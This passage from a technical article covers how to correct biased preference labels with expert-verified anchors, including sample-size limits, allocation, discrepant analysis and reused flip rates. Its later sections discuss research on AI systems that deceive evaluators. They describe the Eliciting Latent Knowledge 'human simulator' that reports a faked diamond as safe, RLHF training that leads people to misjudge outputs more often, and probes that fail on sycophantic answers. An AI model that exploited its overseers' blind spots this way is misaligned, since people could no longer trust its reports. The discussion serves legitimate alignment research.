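The ceiling holds for any number of unverified labels and for every unbiased method that uses only the labels, not the content of the answers. The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. The data depend on three unknown numbers: the true rate and the judge's accuracy for each of the two possible correct answers. Dorner and colleagues calculated the bound for the true rate and found that it equals the variance of weighted residual correction, so no other unbiased formula that uses the same labels can reduce the number of anchors further.

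The next table applies this limit when the longer answer is better half the time and raters are equally accurate on both kinds of pair. ρ is then 2 × accuracy − 1.

| Raters' accuracy | ρ² | Largest saving factor | Anchors for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 369 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 288 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 1.96 | 196 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.78 | 138 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 5.26 | 73 |

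Raters have to be right about 85% of the time to halve the number of anchors needed. The simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggest that a judge becomes worth using at a ρ² of about 0.4, where the effective sample was about 1.5 times as large as the human sample. In the table's setting, that ρ² corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 82%, which the raters in the running example don't reach.

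The Rogan-Gladen formula beats using the verified labels alone only when the judge is accurate. A result in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* implies that the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time when the true rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item. At that accuracy, weighted correction needs only half as many verified labels as an estimate based on those labels alone.

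When one answer is usually correct, a rater's high agreement with experts does not guarantee that the rater's labels will reduce the number of verified comparisons needed. If a system truly wins 90% of its comparisons, a rater who picks it at random 90% of the time, without reading anything, agrees with the experts in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comparisons and has no average bias. But the rater's labels have zero correlation with the experts' labels, so they don't reduce the number needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%.

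#### The twofold limit

The same paper proves that the saving is at most twofold when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges. The proof assumes that the judge's agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% and no higher than the system's true score. Developers usually face this situation when they evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge.

This example shows where the factor of two comes from. A system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the answers. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and its 10 mistakes are all rejections of correct ones, so only half of its 20 rejections are right. This gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a saving factor of 1.8. The factor approaches 2 as both accuracies approach 100%. It goes no higher because the judge always makes at least as many mistakes as the system, so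 even in the best case at least half of its rejections are mistaken.

The formal proof fixes the system's score and the judge's agreement, varies how the judge's mistakes divide between the two kinds, and checks every point where the correlation could be highest. If the judge accepts every wrong answer, the saving factor can't exceed 1.125. The paper also gives a limit for better judges. If a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the saving factor is at most 2/ε, so the limit is four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes.

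Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of verified labels needed on three benchmarks. MMLU and TruthfulQA are sets of questions with known answers, and in MT-Bench experts compared chatbots' answers in pairs. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor was below two, often well below, except when the strongest judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, and the factor slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. When MMLU was divided into its 57 subjects, the factor exceeded two in only 6 subjects with Claude judging GPT-4, and in only 1 with Llama 3.1 405B judging it.

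These models date from 2023 and 2024. A current judge would save more labels when assessing these older systems, but the theorem still applies when the judge assesses a system as good as itself.

The same mathematics applies to human judges. Dorner and colleagues state that their results cover crowdworkers measured against experts, and that crowdworkers' labels have low value if their majority vote is less accurate than the system under evaluation, but they did not test this on people. For preference labels, the system's score is its true win rate. If a system truly wins 80% of its comparisons and raters agree with experts on 75% of them, the formula limits the saving factor to 1.44.

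The twofold limit does not apply to the raters in the running example, because they are right in 75% of pairs while the longer answer is better in only 50%. The general ceiling still applies, and it is lower here, at 1.38. An analyst can exceed it only by using information beyond the two labels, such as the content of the answers, or by getting more accurate labels from the raters.

### Dividing anchors between kinds of comparison

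An analyst who uses the Rogan-Gladen formula has to estimate two flip rates, and an equal number of anchors for each is not always best. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes to divide them as follows:

1. Verify a small pilot set, for example 10 anchors for each correct answer.
2. Estimate the two flip rates from the pilot, and call their ratio κ. In the running example this is 40% / 10% = 4.
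3. Find p, the share of the pool in which the raters choose the longer answer.
4. For every anchor in which the longer answer is better, collect about (1/p − 1) × √κ anchors in which the shorter one is.

With the true values from the running example, the last step gives (1/0.65 − 1) × 2, or 1.08, almost an equal split. The exact optimum is 1.63. The shortcut falls short of it because it assumes that raters are nearly always right, and these raters aren't. A 5-point margin takes 1,014 anchors with an equal split, so neither the shortcut, at 998, nor the optimum, at 959, saves many.

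The division matters more when one kind of answer is usually better. If the longer answer were better in 90% of pairs, the shortcut would need about 28% fewer anchors than an equal split, because nearly all the uncertainty would come from the raters' accuracy on those pairs.

The method also requires the analyst to choose anchors by their correct answer, which is normally unknown until an expert verifies it. It therefore suits constructed pairs or comparisons that experts have already judged.

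*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) allocates human ratings according to features of the items that are known in advance. An AI judge first rates every item, and people then rate a subsample, with more ratings for the types of item on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. The same approach works when human raters take the place of the judge and experts rate the subsample. In the earlier example with two types of prompt, the gap between raters' and verified labels has a standard deviation of 0.42 for factual questions and 0.50 for essays. The best split gives 46% of the anchors to factual questions and 54% to essays. Plain correction needs 350 anchors. Correcting each type separately reduces this to 326 with an equal split and 323 with the best split. An unequal split is worth the trouble only when rater accuracy differs much more between types than it does here.

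Very small groups of anchors can make a correction meaningless. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, audited four language models that recommended products, films and businesses, and measured how often they suggested titles missing from the catalogue. An AI judge checked the titles, and a person labelled 201 of them to measure the judge's errors. For films, only 3 of the labelled titles were missing from the catalogue. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, the estimated rate of missing titles was below zero for three of the four models.

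Ravikumar attributes this to the three labels for missing films, but his published figures suggest that the cause is the 40 labels for films that were in the catalogue. The figures imply that the judge was right about all three missing films and wrongly rejected 1 of the other 40, an estimated false alarm rate of 2.5%. The four models' uncorrected rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, so subtracting 2.5 points makes three of them negative.

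One mistake in 40 is compatible with a false alarm rate from about 0.1% to 13%. To measure a rate of 2.5% within half a point, the audit would have needed about 3,700 films known to be in the catalogue. It also had only three missing films, and a judge that makes no mistakes in three attempts could still overlook up to 63% of missing titles. Ravikumar sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as his main result. On the toy catalogue, where the person had found 41 missing titles, the correction widened the range of the models' rates from 49–61% to 44–65%.

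### Dividing money between verified and ordinary labels

If the raters' labels already exist, the analyst should use all of them and spend the whole budget on verification. If the analyst has to pay for both, the best mix depends on their prices. Let T be the total number of comparisons that raters label, n the number of those that experts verify, and c the price of a verification when a rater's label costs 1. The variance of weighted correction is

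variance of the verified labels × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/T]

The cheapest way to reach a given precision is to buy

T/n = √(c × ρ² / (1 − ρ²))

With c = 50 and the ρ² of 0.275 from the running example, this gives about 4.4 ordinary labels per anchor. A 5-point margin then requires 303 anchors and about 1,320 ordinary labels, which cost 16,470 in total. Verifying 384 comparisons without any raters would cost 19,200, so using raters saves 14%. Buying 100,000 ordinary labels would reduce the number of anchors to about 279, but the total would be almost six times the cost of verification alone.

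In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider a different choice. Two AI models guess a number, such as how polite a message is, and the analyst can buy a label giving the true number or pay less for a judgment of which guess is closer. The researchers prove that the analyst always needs some labels. If the guesses are 3 and 5 and a person says 5 is closer, the true number could be anything above 4, and more judgments about the same two guesses would not narrow it down.

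Cheaper judgments are worth buying if they reduce the variance enough for their price. Dong and colleagues start with a small set of true labels, use it to estimate how informative each kind of label would be for each item, and then calculate the probabilities of buying a true label, a comparison or nothing. In their test on online requests, they derived the comparisons from human politeness scores that they treated as true. The comparisons therefore contained no mistakes, so the test doesn't establish how the method would perform with biased raters.

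Other methods use the results so far to decide what to label next. Public leaderboards already do this, for example by collecting more votes on models with similar scores, but this still leaves a lot of uncertainty in the rankings. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 snapshot of the mathematics leaderboard on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The data were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the model in first place.

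Their method combines such votes with an AI judge's predictions. It divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models, so that frequently chosen pairs don't dominate the ranking. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of selection therefore counts 100 times as much as one on a pair that was certain to appear. With a better judge, the platform needs less random selection, because the judge's predictions need less correction. In synthetic experiments, the method cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But Sargent and colleagues prove that the platform can't stop sampling at random unless the judge is perfect.

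An analyst can find more mistakes per hour by sending experts mainly the comparisons on which raters disagree, but must still give every other comparison a known, nonzero chance of selection. Otherwise the anchors contain no information about mistakes that all the raters make. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a sampling rule that makes expensive comparisons less likely to receive a human label but sets a minimum probability for every comparison.

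### How many anchors should each rater label?

Developers can mix anchors into a rater's ordinary work as control questions, which have known answers that the rater does not see. Each control question improves the estimate of the rater's bias but takes the place of a comparison that needs a label.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out this trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013) for people who estimate quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each person's answer is the true value plus a personal bias plus random error. If each person answers ℓ questions, of which k are controls, the average squared error of the combined answers is proportional to

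(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Adding controls lowers the numerator by measuring each person's bias better, but it also lowers the denominator by leaving fewer answers for the questions of interest. The best k is close to the square root of ℓ. For 100 questions, the exact formula gives 9 controls, and using either 1 or 50 instead raises the error by about 65%. If people also differ in how much their answers vary at random, there are more numbers to estimate, and the best k rises to about 15.

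This rule assumes that the developer estimates people's biases from the controls alone. A joint method also uses the ordinary questions, since comparing different people's answers to the same question shows how their biases differ. If each person gives ℓ answers, and there are N ordinary questions and roughly as many people, this method needs only about ℓ/√N controls per person. With 100 answers per person and 10,000 questions, that is one control each. The controls are still needed to set the overall level of bias, which can't be determined by comparing people with each other.

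The joint method's advantage depends on having the right model. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased people but fitted a model that assumed no bias, the joint method needed almost half of all questions to be controls and was still less accurate than the method that uses the controls alone. Real data can violate that assumption. In one of their two datasets, 155 students estimated the prices of household items, and all of them tended to guess too low. In the other, people predicted the results of American football games and showed no systematic bias.

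These numbers are only a guide for preference labels, because a choice between two answers contains less information than a price estimate. Developers also need enough different control questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when the set is small, workers see the same questions again and start to recognise them. By the square-root rule, a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons a week needs about 31 controls, so a set of 80 anchors would run out in the third week.

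Judging whether a particular rater is doing good work takes many more anchors. For preference annotators who label 1,000 comparisons a week, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) estimates that an expert would have to check a few hundred of each annotator's labels for a weekly assessment. The paper calls this infeasible, since a company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts label the data themselves. The square-root rule gives a smaller number because it minimises the average error of the combined answers, in which mistakes about individual raters partly cancel. They don't cancel when a company is deciding whether to retrain or dismiss one rater. The assessment is also harder when the answers are close in quality, because even careful annotators then disagree about half the time.

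### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

When training a model, a developer may care less about measuring the raters' bias than about getting the best model for the money. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) looked for the best mix of correct and weak labels at each budget, using yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one, and the weak labels came from a small language model rather than from people. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

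| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, the developer can't afford enough correct labels to teach the model the task, so it is better to buy only weak ones. On a large budget, weak labels add nothing. A mix was best in between. At $257, the best mix was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each type. At that budget, buying correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about after the first stage added about 2 more points, though the difference is within the experiment's margin of error.

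The budget at which the best choice changes depends on the model. On MMLU, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's existing knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples. Larger models already have more knowledge relevant to such tasks and need labels mainly to identify the question, so a developer training a strong model gains less from many cheap labels.

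Mallen and Belrose did not try to measure or correct the errors in the weak labels, and a small model's errors may not resemble a human preference for longer answers. When weak labels all err in the same direction, buying more of them also strengthens the model's bias, which should make a few correct labels more valuable than in this experiment. With a correction such as DDPO, the developer could keep using the cheap labels, but the part of its error bound that depends on the anchors shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of anchors.

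Training a general reward model takes far more good labels than measuring a bias does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used about 290,000 curated comparisons to train a model that beat earlier ones. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part of the work over about nine months. They spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Verification by specialists can cost far more, since the professionals in GDPval took over an hour per comparison.

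## What if the anchor set does not resemble the comparisons being corrected?

The sample sizes above apply when the analyst draws anchors at random from the comparisons being corrected. Developers often choose anchors differently. They may ask experts to review only the pairs on which raters disagreed, reuse anchors from an older model, or verify only questions with checkable answers. Even a random set becomes outdated as the model and the raters change. In all these cases, adding more anchors of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

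### Reviewing only the disputed pairs

Disputed pairs seem like the best use of experts' time, because when two raters disagree about a pair, one of them must be wrong. Suppose two raters with the flip rates from the running example independently label the same 1,000 pairs, and experts settle every disagreement correctly.

| | Both raters right | Raters disagree | Both raters wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
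| Longer answer truly better | 405 | 90 | 5 | 500 |
| Shorter answer truly better | 180 | 240 | 80 | 500 |
| All pairs | 585 | 330 | 85 | 1,000 |

The experts review a third of the pairs but never see the 8.5% on which both raters are wrong, and nearly all of those mistakes favour the longer answer. In the final labels the longer answer wins 405 + 90 + 80 = 575 times, or 57.5% instead of 50%, so the review removes only half of the original 15-point bias.

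The raters also look more accurate than they are. An analyst who treats the final labels as correct would estimate each rater's flip rates at 8% and 28% instead of 10% and 40%. Using only the disputed pairs as anchors causes a different error. In each disputed pair, one rater is right and the other is wrong, so the average flip rate is 50% whichever answer is better. The Rogan-Gladen denominator is then zero, and residual correction subtracts 23 points instead of 15.

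Raters who share their mistakes make the problem worse, because they rarely disagree. Suppose the two raters have the same opinion of every pair but each misclicks on 5% of them, as in the earlier example with five raters. Experts would review the 9.5% of pairs on which the raters disagree, both raters would be wrong on another 23%, and the longer answer would still win 63.5% of the time.

Medical researchers argued about the same shortcut in the 1990s. New DNA-based tests for infections such as chlamydia appeared to find cases that the standard laboratory culture missed. In a procedure called discrepant analysis, researchers retested the samples on which the two tests disagreed and accepted the shared result for the rest. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, used a typical published example to show that this can substantially overestimate the shares of infected and of uninfected people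 whom a test classifies correctly. Hadgu's more basic objection is that the new test helps determine who counts as infected, and so helps set the standard for judging its own accuracy. Raters also help set the standard for judging their own accuracy when their agreement decides which labels count as correct.

*The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a review of evidence standards for laboratories, still cites discrepant testing as an example of a practice that introduces bias. Retesting can be useful if it doesn't change the accuracy figures. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated samples on which the new test and the comparison method disagreed, and reported the findings without recalculating the test's accuracy.

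The remedy is to review a random share of the agreed pairs as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* attributes this design to a 1998 proposal by Meier, and adds a way to estimate accuracy and approximate confidence intervals without assuming that the two tests err independently. For preference labels, it works like this:

1. Experts review all 330 disputed pairs and a random tenth of the 670 agreed pairs.
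2. Among the 67 agreed pairs, they should find about 8 labels that wrongly favour the longer answer, and on average 0.5 that wrongly favour the shorter one.
3. Each of these pairs had a 10% chance of selection, so the analyst counts it ten times. The estimated totals are 80 and 5 mistakes.
4. The corrected count is 575 − 80 + 5 = 500, which is right.

This estimate is correct on average but imprecise, because most of its uncertainty comes from those few agreed pairs. With 400 reviews from a very large pool, and the average of the two raters' labels as the starting point, the 95% margin of error on the true preference rate is about 5.5 points if 330 reviews go to disputed pairs and 70 to agreed ones. It is 3.7 points if the reviews follow the proportions in the pool, with 132 disputed pairs and 268 agreed ones. Concentrating on disputed pairs is therefore an inefficient way to measure bias,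 though it works well for repairing individual labels. In the best design for measuring bias, a disputed pair is only about 1.3 times as likely to be reviewed as an agreed one.

The chance of selection also must not be too small. If experts reviewed only 1% of the agreed pairs, about 7 pairs, a single mistake would count 100 times and move the estimated preference rate by 10 points.

### Reusing flip rates from another system

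Verification is expensive, so a developer may want to measure the raters' flip rates once and use them to correct labels on later models. This works only if raters make mistakes at the same rates on the new model's answers. Suppose the new model pads its answers more skilfully, so raters choose the longer answer 50% of the time when it is worse, up from 40%. They still choose it 90% of the time when it is better. If the longer answer is still better in half of the pairs, raters choose it 70% of the time overall. With the old flip rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate of (0.70 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 60%, when the longer answer is actually better in 50% of pairs.

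Fiedler derives the error for the general case. Let J be the old denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1:

error = [θ × (change in q₁) − (1 − θ) × (change in q₀)] / J

Here q₀ has fallen by 0.1, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5, or 10 points. If J were 0.1, the same change in the raters would cause an error of 50 points. Subtracting the old average error of 15 points would give 55%, which is closer to the truth in this example because it involves no division.

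Fiedler tested the assumption with AI judges, to which the same formulas apply. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The shared correction used flip rates that Fiedler measured only on Qwen's answers. The separate correction used weighted residual correction, with anchors from both models and the same total number of verified labels.

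| Subject and judge | True gap | Uncorrected | Shared correction | Separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected judgments in every row. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the flip rates measured on Qwen's answers did not describe Mistral's errors on Gemma's.

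The shared correction could not have helped, because when two systems share flip rates, the corrected gap is the uncorrected gap divided by J. Dividing by a positive number smaller than 1 enlarges a gap but never changes its direction, so if the raw judgments favour the wrong system, the corrected ones will too. For Mistral Large in biology, J measured on Qwen was 0.38, so the correction turns a gap of −12.7 into about −33. Fiedler proves that weighted correction has the same limitation when it shares anchors between systems, because the only weight that removes the bias is then 1/J, which makes the method identical to Rogan-Gladen.

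Fiedler recommends comparing J between systems before sharing flip rates, but passing this check doesn't show that sharing is safe. In maths, the 95% interval for Mistral Large's difference in J included zero, yet the correction with shared flip rates gave an interval from −15.6 to −3.0 points when the true gap was close to zero.

Separate anchors for each system are more reliable. In maths, the intervals from separate correction contained the true gap. In biology, the estimates were in the right direction but about three times too large, and with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval excluded the true gap. Fiedler had chosen the anchor questions at random, so an unlucky draw is one possible explanation. The results for the two judges relied on the same pool of verified answers, so they aren't independent evidence against this explanation.

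Separate anchors also require new verification for every new system. Checking whether the old flip rates still hold can take more anchors than starting again. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the 40% flip rate has risen to 50%, the analyst needs about 190 new anchors in which the shorter answer is better, or about 380 random ones. About 310 random anchors would be enough to estimate the new preference rate within 5 percentage points without using the old flip rates.

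### Anchors that exist only where answers can be checked

Some comparisons cannot be verified. Tests can show whether a short program works, but even experts may be unable to tell which of two long research plans is sounder. An analyst who uses anchors from short programs to correct labels on research plans has to assume that the labels are biased in the same way for both.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how this assumption could fail even if every verified label is correct. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake would look as good as one that protects it. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, which uses the system's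 internal representation of what is happening to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would do perfectly on such training data. One, called the direct translator, reports what the system's internal representation implies about the diamond. The other, called the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the video. When people judge every training case correctly, the two give identical answers, so training cannot favour either one. They differ only when a theft is too sophisticated for people to notice, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

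The same ambiguity applies to a reward model trained on verified labels. It could learn to give higher scores to answers that are better, or to answers that look better to a careful expert. On short programs, these are the same answers. Verified labels separated the true reward r from the raters' bias b because the two predicted different labels. Here, both possibilities predict the same label for every anchor, so more anchors of this kind would not distinguish them.

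Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to build better training data, and find a counterexample to each:

- **A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the result.** This exposes a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who considers every trick a person could invent, would still pass and would still miss tricks that depend on facts no person knows.
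- **AI assistants help people to understand more.** Training may give the system knowledge at a lower cost than anyone could explain it to people, so the system could still exploit facts that the people and their assistants have not reached.
- **People adopt whatever way of understanding the world predicts the video best.** That understanding might not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond", and people could then no longer use it to answer the question.

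A developer could also favour reporters with some property that honest ones should have, for example by rewarding answers that vary more with the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, in which a human simulator uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues think training on easy questions would plausibly produce the direct translator, since the system already has to understand the situation to predict the video, but they object that nothing in the training data guarantees this.

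For preference labels, the first of their three strategies is the most practical. A specialist can construct pairs with planted flaws that most raters would miss. Such anchors penalise a reward model that imitates ordinary raters, but they do not cover flaws the specialist could not have thought of.

### Would a small, nearly perfect set be enough?

Alignment researchers have discussed a more optimistic plan. People would label a modest number of responses, perhaps 10,000, without time pressure, and check the labels repeatedly until they were almost certain every one was correct. The developer would train the reward model only on these labels and rely on it to generalise to harder cases. This would keep raters' systematic errors out of the training data.

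Careful labelling also removes one advantage of the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues point out that whenever people make a mistake in the training labels, a reporter that copies human judgment predicts the label better than one that reports the truth. If 1% of 10,000 labels contained typical human errors, the human simulator would have the advantage on those 100. With no errors, the two reporters would predict the labels equally well, and training could produce either one. The plan therefore depends more on how models generalise than on how carefully people label.

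Evidence on generalisation from easy to hard questions is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier findings. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data, and Sun and colleagues found that reward models can generalise from easy to hard even when models that write answers may not. Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty differently, estimating it for each question in six benchmarks from which of more than 4,000 language models had answered correctly. They sorted the questions by difficulty into ten equal groups, then fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

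Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and models sometimes did worse than before training. For instance, a model trained on the easiest group of MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, did well on the neighbouring groups but much worse from the middle of the range upwards. The pattern was similar across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

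For an anchor set, however, the important gap is between questions people can check and questions they can't, which Kordi and colleagues did not measure. They found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or number of reasoning steps, had little relation to difficulty for models. Questions that are easy for people will therefore include many that are hard for models, which could make generalisation easier than their results suggest.

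The training method also matters. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones, while those trained on the hardest levels could also solve simple tasks. But *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training only on easy problems improved results on harder ones with nearly every method tested. The exception was ordinary fine-tuning on examples, which Kordi and colleagues used. When the harder problems were presented in a different form from the easy ones, the gains were almost zero or negative. A developer who trains on short programs and hopes for better judgments of research plans changes both the form and the difficulty.

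None of these studies tests whether a model learns the truth or something that usually accompanies it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers gave a language model a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems and tried several ways of getting it to identify the correct one. One method trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, using an easy dataset labelled with which of two numbers is larger. Other methods used no labels. The researchers then added an irrelevant feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair.

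When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement is more prominent in the model's representation and so displaces correctness more easily. Nearly all methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked which were factually correct.

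The easy-to-hard method did well in one important case, telling malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. The researchers measured the probability that a method ranks a random malicious example as more suspicious than a random safe one, which is 50% for guessing. With the larger of two models, the probe trained on number comparisons reached 87%, while no other method exceeded 75%. With the smaller model, it reached only 67%.

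In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also found that generalisation fails when a model agrees with the user. They trained probes to recognise true statements of one kind, such as logical truths or facts about fictional worlds, and tested them on other kinds. The probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, but when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, they scored about 0.55 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, little better than chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including these changed answers, did well on every kind.

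So the model contained a general signal of truth, but probes trained on the narrower sets did not detect it. Training a model as a chatbot appears to make the probes transfer less well. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, transfer to the sycophantic answers scored 0.74 before chatbot training and 0.62 after.

These results support making the anchor set broad as well as accurate. It should include pairs in which the better answer contradicts the user, and pairs in which the better answer is shorter or less confident. If the better answer in every anchor is also the one that agrees with the user, a reward model can fit all the anchors by rewarding agreement.

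An analyst can also test generalisation within the checkable pairs, for example by fitting a correction to pairs that experts settle in ten minutes and testing it on pairs that take them several hours. A correction that fails this test should not be trusted on pairs that no expert can settle, and even if it passes, the analyst is still assuming that it works on those pairs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about training AI systems for research, where generalisation cannot be measured directly on tasks whose results nobody can evaluate. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail unnoticed on such tasks until the consequences are severe.

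### When the answers and the raters change

Training a model for raters' approval moves its answers towards the raters' blind spots. In experiments on question answering and programming, Wen and colleagues compared how often people misjudged the correctness of a model's outputs before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward used in training | Misjudged before | Misjudged after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
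| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people judged its answers correctly only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If right and wrong answers were equally common, J would have gone from positive to negative. An analyst who kept using the old flip rates would then see the corrected accuracy fall whenever the model improved.

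Developers can verify a new batch of the current model's answers in each round of training. Reweighting old anchors with density ratios is not a full substitute, because the old anchors contain no examples of a persuasive trick that the earlier model never used. Small batches are slow to reveal change, however. In the running example, with 80 new anchors per round, the difference between two rounds has a margin of error of about 15 points, which is as large as the bias itself. Pooling several rounds gives a more precise estimate, but it describes the average of past models rather than the current one.

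Raters also behave differently on the anchor set, especially if they can tell which comparisons are tests. As mentioned earlier, workers learn to recognise control questions drawn from a small pool, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* points out that annotators can also collude. It proposes using preference questions with highly certain answers as controls to check whether annotators are making an effort. Such questions suit that purpose, but they are probably easier than ordinary ones, which would make them a poor sample for measuring bias.

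Raters will look too accurate if they recognise the anchors or find them easier than their ordinary work. Suppose they make half as many mistakes on the anchors, so that the measured flip rates are 5% and 20% instead of 10% and 40%. If the longer answer is truly better in half of the pairs, residual correction subtracts only 7.5 points, lowering the estimate from 65% to 57.5%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 60%.

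A platform can make new control questions by automatically altering older ones, but the altered questions may still differ from ordinary work. A safer method is to choose anchors at random from comparisons that raters have already labelled, and only then send them to experts. Raters can't treat these pairs differently, because nobody knows which ones will become anchors until after they are labelled. The delay means that the developer can't use such anchors to give raters immediate feedback, and may have trained on the biased labels before the experts finish.

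## Does calibration still work when the experts share the raters' bias?

A correction removes only the part of the raters' bias that the experts do not share. Suppose experts choose the longer answer in 95% of the pairs where it is better and in 25% of the pairs where it is worse. In the running example, where the longer answer is better in 50% of pairs, the experts are right in 85% of pairs, compared with 75% for the raters. But they choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs.

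### Where the correction ends up

Let s₁ be the probability that experts choose the longer answer when it is better, and s₀ the probability that they choose it when it is worse. If the longer answer is truly better in a share θ of pairs, experts choose it at the rate

h = s₁θ + s₀(1 − θ)

Residual correction takes the raters' rate p and adds the average gap between expert and rater labels on the anchors. That gap has an expected value of h − p, so

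expected estimate = p + (h − p) = h

The true share θ does not appear in the last line. In the example the correction subtracts 5 points from the raters' 65% and arrives at 60%, so it finds 5 of their 15 points of bias. The error that remains is the experts' own:

h − θ = s₀(1 − θ) − (1 − s₁)θ = 12.5 − 2.5 = 10 points

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same expression for people who mark AI answers as right or wrong. With randomly drawn anchors, the Rogan-Gladen formula and weighted correction also give 60%. A reward model whose only input is length, trained with DDPO on these anchors, would still score longer answers 0.41 higher, down from 0.62 without correction.

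The raters' apparent accuracy depends on which pairs the experts get wrong, but the 60% does not. The table compares two cases, using 200 anchors and a pool of 10,000 pairs.

| | Labels all correct | Experts err independently of raters | Experts err only where raters also err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' apparent flip rate, longer labelled better | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| Raters' apparent flip rate, shorter labelled better | 40% | 43% | 19% |
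| Corrected preference rate | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 95% margin of error | ±6.7 points | ±7.6 points | ±4.4 points |

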